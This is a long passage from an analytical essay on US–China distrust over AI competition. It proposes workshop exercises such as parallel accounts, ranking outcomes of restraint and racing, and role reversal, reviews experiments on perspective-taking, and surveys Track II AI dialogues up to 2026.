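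They defined "strategic distrust" as a belief that the other side will pursue its main long-term goals "at concerted cost to your own side's core prospects and interests", in a passage quoted by *Strategic Distrust in the Age of China's Rise* (2012), a review of the report. They did not expect the two accounts to remove the distrust. According to The Diplomat (2012), they reasoned that leaders manage distrust better when they are confident that they accurately understand how the other side's leaders think.

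The opposed readings were easy to see side by side. Introducing an interview with Lieberthal carried by Public Radio Tulsa (2012), the host Robert Siegel said Americans thought they were encouraging Beijing to play a constructive part in the international system, while the Chinese thought the United States was trying to contain them. He also mentioned a difference that was not a mirror image. Americans saw China as a rising power, and the Chinese saw the United States as a declining one.

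A facilitator could give one writer from each side the same list of five or six events, perhaps beginning with the chip controls of October 2022. Each writes about a thousand words on what happened and why. The other writer may question the facts but may not change the interpretation. Everyone then reads both accounts and marks which facts appear in both, which appear in only one, and where the writers draw different conclusions from the same fact.

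At those places, the facilitator asks what each writer is comparing the event with. Kelman used this question to explain how Israelis and Palestinians could disagree so completely about Camp David. Israelis found Prime Minister Ehud Barak's offer generous because they compared it with those of earlier Israeli leaders, while Palestinians found it inadequate because they compared it with the least they could accept. Israelis also saw no compromise in a Palestinian claim to all of the West Bank and Gaza, but Palestinians thought it was an enormous compromise because those territories were only 22 per cent of the land they had originally claimed.

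The chip controls can be read in the same two ways, both consistent with the facts. An American writer who compares them with the Cold War embargo on the Soviet Union will find them limited, while a Chinese writer is more likely to compare them with the much looser rules of 2020 and find them drastic.

Reading parallel accounts can also harden opinions. *Be Unashamedly Wary of China's Rise*, a Washington Examiner commentary on the 2012 report, welcomed the report as an admission by the American foreign policy establishment that the Chinese saw the relationship as "very much a zero-sum" game. A reader who treats the other side's account as a confession will come away more suspicious. Reading the two accounts in a group helps a little, because someone can ask how the reader's own country would look to a foreigner who read its account the same way.

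A single writer cannot represent a whole country, and may downplay domestic disagreements to give a clear national view. Each team can reduce this problem by noting in the margin where its members disagree with their writer.

Wang and the American China scholar Mike Lampton also wrote an essay together in a single voice, discussed in Sinica Podcast's *Edge of Ruin*. A joint text can show that two people from rival countries agree on a good deal, including the danger of mirror-image threat narratives, but readers can't tell what position each writer started from.

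### Ranking the outcomes of restraint and racing

Each participant gets a sheet with four outcomes: both countries hold back, only the United States races, only China races, or both race. They rank the outcomes from best to worst, first as they think their own government would and then as they think the other government would. The facilitator collects the sheets before any discussion because participants would otherwise change their answers to be polite to each other.

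The facilitator must first define restraint, since participants will otherwise rank different things. Restraint could mean that for a year neither country trains a model with more computing power than any model has used so far, and that each lets inspectors check. A participant might accept that rule but refuse a ban on military AI.

The facilitator puts the answers on the board and looks for the perceptual dilemma, in which both teams put mutual restraint first for their own government and guess that the other government would put racing alone first. If a team puts racing alone first for its own side, the suspicion about that side was correct, at least as far as its own members can judge. There are 24 possible orders, so few people will guess the whole ranking correctly. The outcome they put first matters most.

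Kelman reports a similar mistake among Israelis and Palestinians. Jacob Shamir and Khalil Shikaki surveyed both publics with the same questions in the years after Camp David, and each underestimated the other's support for a two-state solution. Each also underestimated support among its own people. A workshop could test whether participants misjudge their own side by adding a third ranking, in which they guess what most of their team wrote. An American who privately favours restraint may keep quiet only because he thinks the other Americans would object.

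The exercise is limited because its "real" answers come only from the people in the room. They do not decide policy, they may not know what their leaders want, and most people would rather appear peaceful. Participants can be wrong about five Chinese researchers and still be right about the Chinese leadership. Secret ballots reduce the temptation to look good, and asking participants to list the evidence for their own government's ranking shows how much they know.

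### Official lines, translation and blame

Chinese participants in such workshops might recite the Foreign Ministry's position, and American participants the White House's. Rapoport's opponent argued similarly in 1961 that the parties to a dispute between nations "are not free agents" but answer to constituencies that will criticise every move. Kelman addressed this problem mainly by inviting influential people who were not serving officials and forbidding anyone to quote them. He also began by asking each side to describe the range of opinion at home, which is easier to do honestly than giving one's own opinion.

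These measures protect people unequally. An American researcher who criticises the chip controls risks little, but a Chinese researcher may be sitting beside a colleague who will report on the meeting, and no facilitator's rule can prevent that. Kelman occasionally arranged meetings between one Israeli and one Palestinian who wanted complete privacy, and this might work better for some Chinese participants too. An official line is still useful in role reversal, where the other team has to understand it well enough to state it fairly.

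Participants can also become too close as a group. Kelman found that this could make them lose credibility at home, so he wanted the alliance between them to remain uneasy.

Translation is a problem for every exercise that uses documents. "Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust", the 2012 report by Wang and Lieberthal, shows how much can change even when the authors are friendly and careful. The title of the Chinese edition puts China before the United States, as Chinese usage normally does, and replaces "distrust" with *huyi*, "mutual suspicion", which attributes the problem equally to both countries. Americans call one Chinese policy "military-civil fusion", but the translators of the 2017 plan chose "military-civilian integration", which sounds milder. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, which is much less ambitious.

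Participants should have each passage in both languages, with a translation that a Chinese and an American reader have agreed on in advance. In the exercise without names, the facilitator can also give half the group a second translation of one passage. If the two translations get ratings of 3 and 5, the group can learn very little about the two countries from a two-point difference between Chinese and American passages.

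The most serious objection is that the morning's exercises amount to a polite demand to admit equal fault. An American thinking about the Uyghurs, or a Chinese participant thinking about the chip controls, may refuse to take part on those terms, with some reason. Kelman's workshops had a "no-fault" rule, which asked people to treat the conflict as a shared problem rather than spend the time deciding who was right. Participants were equals only in the sense that each side's concerns equally deserved to be heard. Kelman said explicitly that the rule did not mean both sides were equally right or equally wrong.

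Kelman's own example shows that two accounts can mirror each other even when one is closer to the truth. He considered both the Israeli and the Palestinian accounts of Camp David flawed, but he quoted political scientist Jeremy Pressman's judgement that the Palestinian one was "significantly more accurate". Facilitators should explain this at the start, and after every comparison they should ask where the accounts differ as well as where they match. Participants who think the symmetry is false can then contribute to the exercise instead of walking out.

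### A half-day session

Suppose five Americans and five Chinese, mostly researchers and former officials, meet for four hours with three facilitators. A week earlier, the participants received four pages of reading in both languages. Two pages contain the opening of the 2017 plan, its goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and its paragraph on military-civil fusion. The other two contain the Manhattan Project recommendation, the commissioners' definition of AGI, and their account of why the United States needed to act. A note explains how much authority each body has.

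| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 9.00 | Ground rules; everyone ranks the four outcomes and hands in the sheet |
| 9.20 | Teams fill in their grids in separate rooms |
| 9.55 | Teams compare the grids |
| 10.45 | Break |
| 11.00 | Role reversal on both documents |
| 12.15 | Facilitator reveals the rankings |
| 12.45 | Teams choose what to check afterwards |

The exercise without names would not work here, because everyone would recognise both documents. Parallel accounts take too long to write in a morning, but participants could prepare them for a second meeting.

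The two grids might look like this. The entries are invented, but each is based on an argument officials or analysts in that country have made, or on a guess their rivals could easily make about them.

| | American team's entry | Chinese team's entry |
|---|---|---|
| United States, in American eyes | Reacting late to decades of Chinese industrial policy. The recommendation was only advice. | *Guess:* Entitled to stay first, so its own lead needs no explanation. |
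| China, in American eyes | Working to a 2030 deadline for dominance, with companies that must help the army. | *Guess:* A threat whatever it does, because of its political system. |
| United States, in Chinese eyes | *Guess:* A declining power that China can overtake. | Planning a decisive technology on the model of the atomic bomb while cutting off China's chips. |
| China, in Chinese eyes | *Guess:* Returning to its rightful place as the world's leading country. | Catching up with countries that moved first, mainly to develop its economy. |

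The Chinese team will not sign the guess about a declining power. They say that some of them do think the United States is declining, but that the guess leaves out how the recommendation worried them. The Americans partly accept the guess about China's political system, but want to add that their concern rests on things Beijing has done, such as using AI to monitor the Uyghurs.

After those corrections, the facilitator asks what the teams' descriptions of their own countries have in common. Both teams say their country was responding late to somebody else, which is also how the State Council and the American commissioners justified their proposals. The facilitator then asks how the two documents differ. An American participant points out that China's cabinet adopted the Chinese plan, while the American recommendation came from an advisory body. A Chinese participant replies that the plan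 covers many uses of AI, including in orchards and courtrooms, while the recommendation concerns only AGI.

After the break, an American tries to state the Chinese case against the recommendation and says that Beijing is afraid of losing the race to AGI. The Chinese team objects that China had not entered such a race. On the second attempt, the American says that a body advising Congress had compared AI to the Manhattan Project, that China was already losing access to advanced chips, and that Chinese leaders had to consider that Washington might mean it. The Chinese team accepts this and adds that the Department of Energy repeated the comparison six months later.

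The Americans now have to say when the Chinese reading would be right. They suggest three conditions: Congress pays for the programme, Washington refuses any limits that would bind both countries, and Washington intends to use AGI to compel others. The first condition did not hold in the year that followed, because Congress did not create the programme, but the third is much harder to check.

A Chinese participant then states the American case about the 2017 plan, which is that a government with which the United States has serious disputes set a date for leading the world in a technology with military uses, and asked companies and universities to work with its army. The Americans accept this at once, so the facilitator asks what is missing, and they add that the plan also shows the government's interest in monitoring the public mood. The Chinese team says the American reading would be right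 if Beijing could direct companies and cities towards a single goal, if the army could take whatever they built, and if the leadership meant to use a lead against other countries. The plan leaves much of the work to local governments and companies, which counts against the first condition. The army's purchases from private technology firms give some support to the second.

At 12.15 the facilitator puts the rankings on the board. Suppose four of the five Americans put mutual restraint first for Washington, and four guessed that Beijing would put racing alone first. Three of the five Chinese participants put mutual restraint first for Beijing, two put racing alone first, and all five guessed that Washington would prefer to race alone. Most participants then fit the perceptual dilemma, but the two Chinese participants who ranked racing alone first do not. The facilitator should take time to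 discuss their rankings, because they may be right about Beijing, in which case the Americans who guessed the same are also right.

In the last 15 minutes, each team picks one condition from the role reversal and agrees to look for evidence on it. The American team might find out what Congress has funded since 2024. The Chinese team might look for cases where a private AI company turned down work for the army.

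## Whether seeing the other side's view reduces hostility

Workshop exercises like these are based on the hope that people will fear a rival less if they understand its point of view. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by having people imagine a rival's view, argue its case, learn what it really thinks or hear from its members. The experiment closest to the US–China case had one of the more discouraging results.

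### An imagined crisis between the United States and China

In their 2016 experiments on imagined confrontations in the South China Sea and Hawaii, Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek also tested a way to reduce suspicion. They asked some respondents to consider the other side's view of the situation before saying what their own country should do.

Abbe reports that when the rival de-escalated, Americans who had first considered China's view became more willing to de-escalate in return, but Chinese respondents who had first considered the American view became more willing to escalate.

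Asking people to imagine what the other side was thinking could have opposite effects because a conciliatory move is ambiguous. Suppose an American warship leaves disputed waters. Washington may want to calm things down, or it may doubt that it would win a fight. Someone in Beijing who tries to imagine the Americans' reasoning gains no new information, so they have to rely on what they already believe about the United States. If they think it is aggressive, they will probably conclude that it has lost its nerve for now and that this is a good time to push. Someone who thinks it is mainly frightened will imagine that the Americans would be relieved if China pulled back too.

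Chinese respondents started out with the more negative view. According to Abbe, they already tended to see American moves as signs of resolve rather than trustworthiness, and perspective-taking strengthened that tendency. They saw de-escalation as weakness. In Kertzer's own summary, perspective-taking "can often lead to escalation rather than cooperation". The published abstract, reproduced in HKU's *Professor Kai QUEK*, adds that it can backfire when people feel their identity or goals are threatened.

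An earlier survey experiment that Quek ran in China with Alastair Iain Johnston in 2015 suggests how much such a threat matters. Respondents thought better of a leader who made concessions in a territorial dispute if the leader cited a reason such as the harm conflict would do to China's development, or accepted United Nations mediation, but worse of one who backed down in the face of American military threats.

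If earlier beliefs produce the effect, it may not be unique to China. Landau-Wells (2024) interprets the results this way in *Effort versus accuracy*. Abbe suggests that Americans have grown more suspicious since 2016 and may now respond more like the Chinese respondents did. Repeating the experiment would test this.

*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a later analysis of replication data from surveys and experiments in China and the United States, finds instead that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation. This does not necessarily contradict the finding about Chinese respondents, because an average across two countries can hide opposite effects in each. The paper also finds that nationalism consistently predicted hawkish views, especially among people who thought the other side's motives were hostile.

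### Competition and cooperation

The same pattern appears when no foreign country is involved. In a study that Abbe reports, students in China's Zhejiang province decided how much money to send to a partner in a game. Taking the partner's perspective led them to send more when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. In the competitive game, it made the students see their partner as less kind, so they trusted the partner less.

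Jason Pierce and colleagues called perspective-taking a "relational amplifier" because it helps cooperating people find shared interests but draws competitors' attention to what their opponents might do to them. In Pierce's experiments, it made competitors more willing to lie to their opponents, apparently because they thought they had to protect themselves.

Perspective-taking can still be useful to competitors. In one study, pairs of Canadian participants played a multi-round arms race simulation, each person trying to maximise their own gains. Pairs in which both people were good at seeing the other's view earned more together and had more peaceful outcomes. Pairs with more empathy, meaning concern for the other person, had fewer peaceful outcomes. The study compared people who already differed in these traits, so it does not show what would happen if a facilitator tried to teach either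 trait.

A review that combined many such studies found that perspective-taking generally helped the person doing it. It helped both parties only when they saw the task as collaborative. This gives some support to Kelman's practice of treating a conflict as a shared problem and keeping bargaining out of the discussions. However, most participants in those studies were students and working adults in North America and Europe, not members of groups in conflict.

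Taking the other side's view did little harm or good in experiments about treaties, a more cooperative setting than a naval crisis. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, a JOP blog post by the political scientists Don Casler and Dylan Groves, describes experiments with nearly 5,000 Americans. All read about an invented but realistic international agreement on either climate change or nuclear weapons. A randomly chosen group had to think about it from the viewpoint of the leader of China or India before saying whether the United States should join.

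This had only a marginal effect on the sample as a whole, but a much larger one among Independents and moderate Republicans. Casler and Groves had expected this difference, because Democrats already tended to support international agreements and committed partisans of either party are harder to persuade. People who described themselves as more empathetic also supported the treaties more, but that is weaker evidence because they may also differ from others in other ways.

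Further tests suggested that the exercise worked mostly by making people feel warmer towards the other country, not by making them calculate its interests more carefully. Warmth may be enough to win support for a climate treaty, but it does little to help an official judge whether a rival will keep its word. The results also suggest that people with weak opinions are the most likely to change them, and most specialists invited to a workshop on AI will have strong ones.

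### Guessing why others feel threatened

People who advise seeing a rival's point of view assume that those who try will get it roughly right. Landau-Wells tested this assumption with 839 Americans on two divisive issues, climate change and illegal immigration.

Everyone first rated how dangerous one of the issues was, from 0 to 100. Half then described their own worries, rating how much each of nine possible harms mattered to them, from bodily injury to a loss of status for their group. The other half guessed how people who were worried about the issue would answer.

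Worried people disagree about what worries them, so there was no single right answer. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people had given. A computer also generated 500 sets of random responses to the questionnaire to show how accurate people would be if they guessed at random.

On average, the guessers did better than chance, but only because of people who had themselves rated the issue at 50 or more. Those who thought it less dangerous did no better than random guessing, and often did worse. They were evidently trying, because their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones, but they misunderstood the people they were thinking about.

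Sharing the belief that the issue was dangerous multiplied the odds of an accurate guess by two to three. If, for example, 40 per cent of those who did not share the belief guessed accurately, doubling the odds would raise the figure to about 57 per cent, and tripling them to about 67. Sharing a party or ideology did not explain the difference.

The people who guessed correctly may have assumed that others' worries were similar to their own, rather than being especially good at judging what others think. The same habit leads intelligence analysts into mirror-imaging, but it works well when the other person really is similar.

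An American who sees the chip controls as a narrow safety measure has no such worries to draw on when asked why Chinese officials fear the controls. If Landau-Wells's result carries over, that person may think hard and still give a plausible but wrong explanation. Trying to imagine how the officials feel might not help either. When Landau-Wells had some guessers consider the worried people's emotions first, their later guesses about threats were not significantly more accurate.

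The US–China case should be harder than the experiment in most respects. The respondents were Americans thinking about other Americans, who had not been described as enemies and had no reason to deceive them. They also had to describe a large and varied group, so many different guesses could count as right, whereas guesses about the views of one leader or a few close advisers have much less room for error.

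Some people are better than others at simple perspective-taking. In another study that Abbe reports, a "director" told participants to move objects in a grid, some of which the director could not see. Among American students, 65 per cent asked for clarification or moved a wrong object, while only one Chinese student did so, on a single trial. A similar study, however, found British and Taiwanese adults about equally prone to such errors. Knowing what another person can see is also very different from knowing what they intend, and Kertzer's Chinese respondents did not become more conciliatory when they considered the American view.

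### Arguing the other side's case

Role reversal requires a person to put the rival's case into words, not just imagine it. The psychologist David Johnson tested it on negotiators from competing groups in the 1960s. It improved their understanding of the opponent's position, but this helped them reach agreement only when the two positions were compatible. When the positions were incompatible, understanding them better tended to make agreement harder, perhaps because the negotiators could now see how much they disagreed.

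In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) tested a competitive form of perspective-taking on 203 people recruited from a university's volunteer pools and courses. Participants argued about divisive American issues such as abortion law, either in a written statement or in an anonymous online debate. Some defended their own opinion and others the opposite one. Judges then tried to identify who was pretending. To win, a participant had to sound sincere and make the better argument.

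Writing the other side's case had a larger effect at first than debating from that side. Immediately afterwards, about 60 per cent of the writers felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them, but the figure fell to 38 per cent at a follow-up about two weeks later. Among those who had debated from the other side, it was in the mid-forties at first and close to half at the follow-up. Opinions on the issue also shifted, and most of the shift lasted. On a five-point scale, debaters who argued the other side had shifted by about 0.6 of a point at first and by 0.5 at the follow-up.

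The experiment gives weaker support to role reversal than these figures suggest. Arguing the other side's position reduced animosity somewhat more than arguing one's own, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Some of the benefit may therefore have come simply from talking to an opponent. The comparison between debating and writing is also shaky. Only 50 people were in the writing groups, and they took part in autumn 2024, around a presidential election, while the debates took place in the previous academic year.

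Participants who convinced the judges did not change their attitudes more than those who failed. If that holds for workshops, a person may benefit from preparing the other side's case even if the restatement never quite satisfies that side. A good restatement would still matter for accuracy. The judges decided only whether an argument sounded sincere, whereas in Rapoport's exercise the people who hold the view decide whether the restatement is accurate.

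Gamba and colleagues estimate that only 16 to 33 per cent of participants, depending on the group, would probably or definitely take part again without payment.

### Correcting exaggerated beliefs

People can also be wrong about what the other side thinks of them. In 2020 the psychologists Jeffrey Lees and Mina Cikara published seven experiments and a survey, with a total of 4,282 participants. Members of competing groups, including American Democrats and Republicans, consistently overestimated how much the other side disliked their group's actions. Partisans whose estimates were less accurate were also more likely to think the other party was obstructing them on purpose. Telling them how inaccurate they were reduced that suspicion, most of all among those who had been least accurate.

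Kai Ruggeri and many co-authors repeated two of the experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using divisions that mattered locally. They found broadly the same exaggeration, and correcting it again helped.

It is less certain how long such gains last. Gamba and colleagues find that most attempts to reduce political animosity lose their effect within weeks, though they count some studies of deliberation and corrected information as exceptions.

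The workshop exercise of ranking outcomes uses this method of correcting beliefs, which seems more promising than the general reminders that Bell and Quek gave their respondents. People may have already considered what they are reminded of, but a correction gives them a fact that conflicts with what they believed.

Correcting a misperception can reduce hostility only if the other side turns out to be less threatening than people believed. An American who thinks nearly everyone in China wants their country to dominate the world might be reassured to learn that 41 per cent told pollsters they do, but one who had assumed that ordinary Chinese people had no such ambition would be alarmed.

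### Asking instead of imagining

Abbe argues from the studies of competition that rivals need to understand each other, and that the more they compete, the more harm an error can do. But competition also feeds the biases that make errors likely. Abbe therefore wants officials to practise perspective-seeking, which means looking for information that could show their assumptions to be wrong and changing their minds when it does.

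Experiments on accuracy support this. Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley, whose work Landau-Wells cites, ran 25 experiments in which they told participants to adopt another person's perspective, then tested how well the participants understood that person. The instruction did not reliably improve accuracy, though it sometimes made participants more confident. In the last experiment, participants became more accurate when they could talk to the other person and ask questions.

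A Chinese participant can tell an American directly what kind of alarm the Manhattan Project recommendation caused. The American does not have to share the alarm or guess at the reason for it. If a workshop team instead spends half an hour guessing at China's motives and runs out of time for corrections, it may leave more confident in a wrong answer than when it arrived. A facilitator who is short of time should therefore skip the guessing and have the Chinese participants explain their views.

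The listener needs to be able to see whoever is answering as a person. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) describes a small trial in which an AI agent spoke for Chinese international students in discussions. One participant said that because the agent was speaking for others, "I did not find myself feeling much empathy toward any of them". Some participants left the perspective-taking to the agent. Some held fewer stereotypes about Chinese students afterwards, but only two people said their attitude towards Chinese people in general had changed, and one of them was in the comparison group.

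Asking a rival for its view, unlike imagining it, also gives the rival a chance to lie. A Chinese official who says that Beijing has no interest in AGI may be telling the truth, repeating an official line or hiding an AGI programme. The American experiments on accuracy did not involve people with a strategic reason to deceive. Because a rival can deceive, Abbe's version of perspective-seeking adds learning the language, studying abroad and checking a rival's words against other evidence to conversation.

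### From survey respondents to a room of experts

Most of these experiments used members of the public or students, who spent a short time on an imagined problem and had nothing to lose by being wrong. Specialists at a US–China workshop would probably behave differently, because they know the documents, have reputations to protect and may meet the same people for years.

How differently political elites and ordinary citizens react is less clear. Kertzer compared the results of 162 experimental treatments tested on both groups and concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two make decisions. Many differences in their attitudes came from the make-up of the elite group, not from expertise. Experts' knowledge therefore does not protect them from the reaction that Chinese respondents had in 2016.

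Group discussion doesn't reliably protect against bias either. In three large experiments, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices, and that more diverse groups did no better. In another experiment, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when they received new information. The adversary was absent from those discussions, whereas a workshop's main advantage is that the adversary is there to object. But each workshop team also meets alone, and its first impressions could harden then. This is another reason to have people write down their own views first.

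Experts may also have reasons to hide their doubts. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about China. Opinions varied more than talk of a Washington consensus suggests, but many participants perceived "groupthink" or what some called "hawkflation". About a quarter of those surveyed mentioned professional pressure. An American who has privately concluded that Beijing is frightened may not say so to American colleagues.

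Experts can also misjudge their own country. Kertzer and co-authors compared seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites consistently overestimated how isolationist the public was. A Chinese participant who asks an American specialist what Americans want may therefore get a sincere but mistaken answer, so it would help to check the polls too.

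Organisers could find out more by testing their own workshops. If more people apply than there are places, organisers could choose participants by lot, give all applicants the same reading, and ask them all the same questions before the workshop, just after it and six months later. They should measure how accurately participants understand the other side separately from goodwill, because a participant who learns that some Chinese colleagues would prefer to race alone has gained understanding without becoming less suspicious. With five participants from each country, a single workshop would prove very little, so several organisers would have to use the same questions and pool their results.

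## What US–China AI dialogues have shown

American and Chinese experts have been meeting to discuss AI and national security since 2019, but nobody seems to have published a before-and-after test of those meetings. Most of the evidence about what the meetings have achieved comes from participants.

### Fourteen rounds since 2019

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) run a Track II dialogue on AI. Chris Meserole, who helped start it at Brookings, explained why it was needed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion among participants from both countries. By about 2018, people in Washington and Beijing were talking about an AI arms race, but the two governments had very little communication on the subject. Meserole worried that a security dilemma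 would draw them into a conflict neither wanted.

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, recalled that Brookings proposed the talks after a session on AI at a Tsinghua conference in July 2019. The first round took place that October, and the teams have since usually met in neutral countries, or online during the pandemic. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the talks in their early years, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that there had been 14 rounds by June 2026.

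The organisers published nothing for the first few years. Meserole thought this privacy, along with dinners and side conversations, helped people trust one another.

Before the early rounds, each team also sent the other memos on how it understood AI. Meserole thought the most useful ones covered how AI systems fail. If American officers think the Chinese army does not realise how easily a targeting system can mistake a bus for a tank, they will expect it to deploy such systems early and will feel pressure to skip some of their own testing. If Chinese officers believe the same about the Americans, both armies will rush. A memo in which Chinese experts describe these failures weakens the American argument for rushing. Experiments suggest that correcting a specific belief in this way works better than a general appeal to see the other side's view. However, the memos showed only what the experts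 understood, and their armies might know less or care less.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote many of the dialogue's scenarios. They began as simple hypotheticals, such as an accident with an AI-enabled weapon, and grew into games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Schneider took care to hide which country had caused the accident, so that participants could discuss the danger without blaming each other. The workshop exercise with the names removed starts in the same way, but its facilitator later reveals the names and asks whether anyone's judgement has changed. By Schneider's account, the dialogue's games never revealed the country. Participants could therefore recognise a shared danger, but they could not find out whether they would have judged the accident more harshly if they had known the other country caused it.

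The two teams also took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider learned something about each side's fears from the scenarios it chose. The games also revealed where participants misperceived each other. Schneider gave no examples, so outsiders cannot tell whether those misperceptions concerned the other country's intentions or only its technology.

### Two glossaries

The dialogue's best-known product is a pair of glossaries, though it is often described as a single shared glossary. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), American experts wrote one and Chinese experts the other. The first terms came out in August 2024, followed by nine more in March 2025 and another in January 2026.

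American and Chinese teams working on a glossary of AI terms deliberately did not try to agree on a single wording for the first six, which included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". Instead, they compared the definitions published by their own governments' agencies. They later moved on to risks, proposing 20 terms at a meeting in Munich in February 2025, and each side then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

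Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who joined the terminology group in 2023, gave the example of "meaningful human control". The group wanted to find out what each country meant by the phrase and why they understood it differently. This perspective-seeking can prevent a dangerous mistake if officials ever negotiate over the phrase. But people who agree on what an autonomous weapon is can still disagree about which country would use one first.

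### Different expectations of AGI

Ryan Hass of Brookings, who chaired the 2025 discussion, noticed that the Chinese participants were more sceptical than the Americans that AGI would arrive soon, or at all. This difference matters a great deal to the idea of a race.

Dong offered two explanations. First, Chinese thinkers tend to see intelligence as something people build up endlessly through experience, so they are wary of anyone who claims to have completed it. Second, Chinese start-ups have to earn money quickly, while American investors can afford to wait for more speculative research. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist on the Chinese team, doubted that the current technology would lead to AGI. Xiao added that Chinese scientists argued fiercely about this among themselves.

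Their answers support Kyle Chan's view that China has been less interested in AGI than Americans assume, though all three were speaking in public and none could speak for the government. These answers are also nearly two years old. By June 2026 Lu was writing that AGI had become a strategic issue that markets alone could not handle. The technology had advanced a great deal in between, which could explain the change in emphasis without any influence from the dialogue.

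The public discussion revealed less about military matters. When a journalist asked how the two armed forces' approaches to AI compared, nobody spoke at first. Schneider then said that the United States had published policies on military AI and that the group was still waiting for comparable Chinese ones.

### Edelman's seven years

Former Obama White House official David Edelman described his seven years in the dialogue in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a United Nations conference where he had just appeared on stage with Xiao. He said the talks took place "in a context not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Xiao had said 18 months earlier that the experts had built trust among themselves. Both accounts can be right, since people who have dined together for years may trust each other while their governments do not.

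Edelman saw the talks mainly as a source of ideas. He said officials do not have time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies", so experts can do that work for them. The governments keep "total deniability" if they dislike the results. He called the arms race an "unhelpful frame". He also thought it important that people in Beijing now admitted AI was moving faster than their government could, a complaint he had heard in Washington for 15 or 20 years.

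Hass, who interviewed him, said progress had been jagged, in that several meetings might achieve nothing and then one would achieve a lot. That may be true, but it makes the dialogue hard to judge, because supporters can explain any run of fruitless meetings by saying that progress is still to come.

### Two accounts of the race

In May 2026, an American and a Chinese contributor each described the "AI race" story in essays for *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026). The National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), a New York organisation that runs Track II talks, produced it with CISS.

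Susan Thornton, a former American diplomat, said American companies were "rocketing ahead" while the government held back from regulating them, partly or wholly because of "the race with China". She still considered it reasonable for the United States to protect its lead by controlling its most advanced technology.

Xiao thought the story of an AI race was misleading because researchers, supply chains and open-source software still cross borders, and that it rewarded speed over safety and worsened mistrust. People who believe in a race, Xiao wrote, interpret "even defensive or precautionary measures as offensive or strategic moves". This closely resembles Bronfenbrenner's mirror-image pattern, though Xiao does not use the term. Xiao also feared that officials would mistake an AI system's malfunction for a deliberate attack and have little time to check.

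Thornton and Xiao both distrust the framing of AI as a race, but only Thornton tries to describe the other country's view. In Thornton's account, China sees an American government racing ahead with few constraints on military AI and perhaps little understanding of it. Thornton adds that this view "may be self-serving as China is behind" but still considers it destabilising. Xiao writes about suspicion in general and never says what Americans fear about China.

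The collection that CISS published in June has only Chinese authors, and Xiao's contribution to it is more critical of the United States. Xiao described the language of a race as a feature of "bilateral discourse" in the joint publication, but wrote in the Chinese collection that it dominates discussion in the United States and that Washington needs "a shift in mindset". Xiao wrote both pieces before President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, so the visit cannot explain the difference. Writing alongside an American may have encouraged Xiao to be more even-handed in the joint publication.

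Lu's essay in the same collection suggests that misperceptions can survive years of dialogue. It presents American policy since 2016 as a systematic effort to reach AGI, from an Obama administration report through both Trump administrations to the Genesis Mission. But the Genesis order does not mention AGI, and American officials disagreed about whether it was close. Lu had taken part in the war games and heard Americans explain their thinking, yet still saw a single plan. Lu also writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, although the Five-Year Plan released three months earlier included a promise to explore paths to it.

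In an essay on military AI, Qi Haotian warns that the United States and China could both "win the race but lose security". He sees the rivalry as more than a security dilemma, because "neither side is motivated merely by a desire to preserve the status quo" and both also hope that AI will change the balance in their favour. Few authors on either side say this about their own country. If Qi is right, clearing up misperceptions would remove only part of the rivalry, because some of what each side suspects about the other is true.

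### What participants said in September 2026

Shortly before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, NPR interviewed four Americans who had taken part in Track II talks.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said that China saw itself as an underdog in AI and was newly willing to talk. In his summary, the Chinese acknowledged that they were behind the United States in some areas, but felt that "AI is too important not to have these dialogues". His account is useful to Americans who see China as a confident challenger. But he linked the shift to advances in the technology and clearer risks, so it does not show that the talks had changed anyone's mind.

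Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at New America, had joined several discussions in Shanghai and Beijing that summer, where she heard "a sense of shared vulnerability and shared precarity created by AI". Edelman, too, named hackers and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups as the clearest shared worries. This is real common ground, but it concerns the technology. An American and a Chinese expert can both dread an AI system that helps terrorists make a virus without thinking any better of each other's governments.

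Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, said that each side feared being held back by the other, the other controlling something essential, and AI becoming a weapon in the wider dispute. That made AI one of the hardest subjects to discuss. These fears mirror each other, though the two sides' worries are not identical. According to NPR, American officials tend to focus on cyberattacks and loss of control, while Chinese officials tend to focus on the stability of their regime and making their own hardware.

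Scott Kennedy of CSIS, who takes part in talks on economics, said the talks helped people in policy circles understand the other side's views and likely reactions. But he also saw a leadership vacuum. He said Track II talks could buy time and prepare the ground, but "they're not going to solve the giant problems on their own".

NPR quoted no Chinese participants, so these are American impressions of what Chinese people think. The interviews also came out in the same week as the Chinese criticism of Dario Amodei's slowdown proposal. Xiao, a member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue from its first round, was among the critics. Years of friendly contact with American experts had not led Xiao to take an American executive's stated motives at face value. (Some Americans did not either.)

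### From quiet talks to the 2024 nuclear statement

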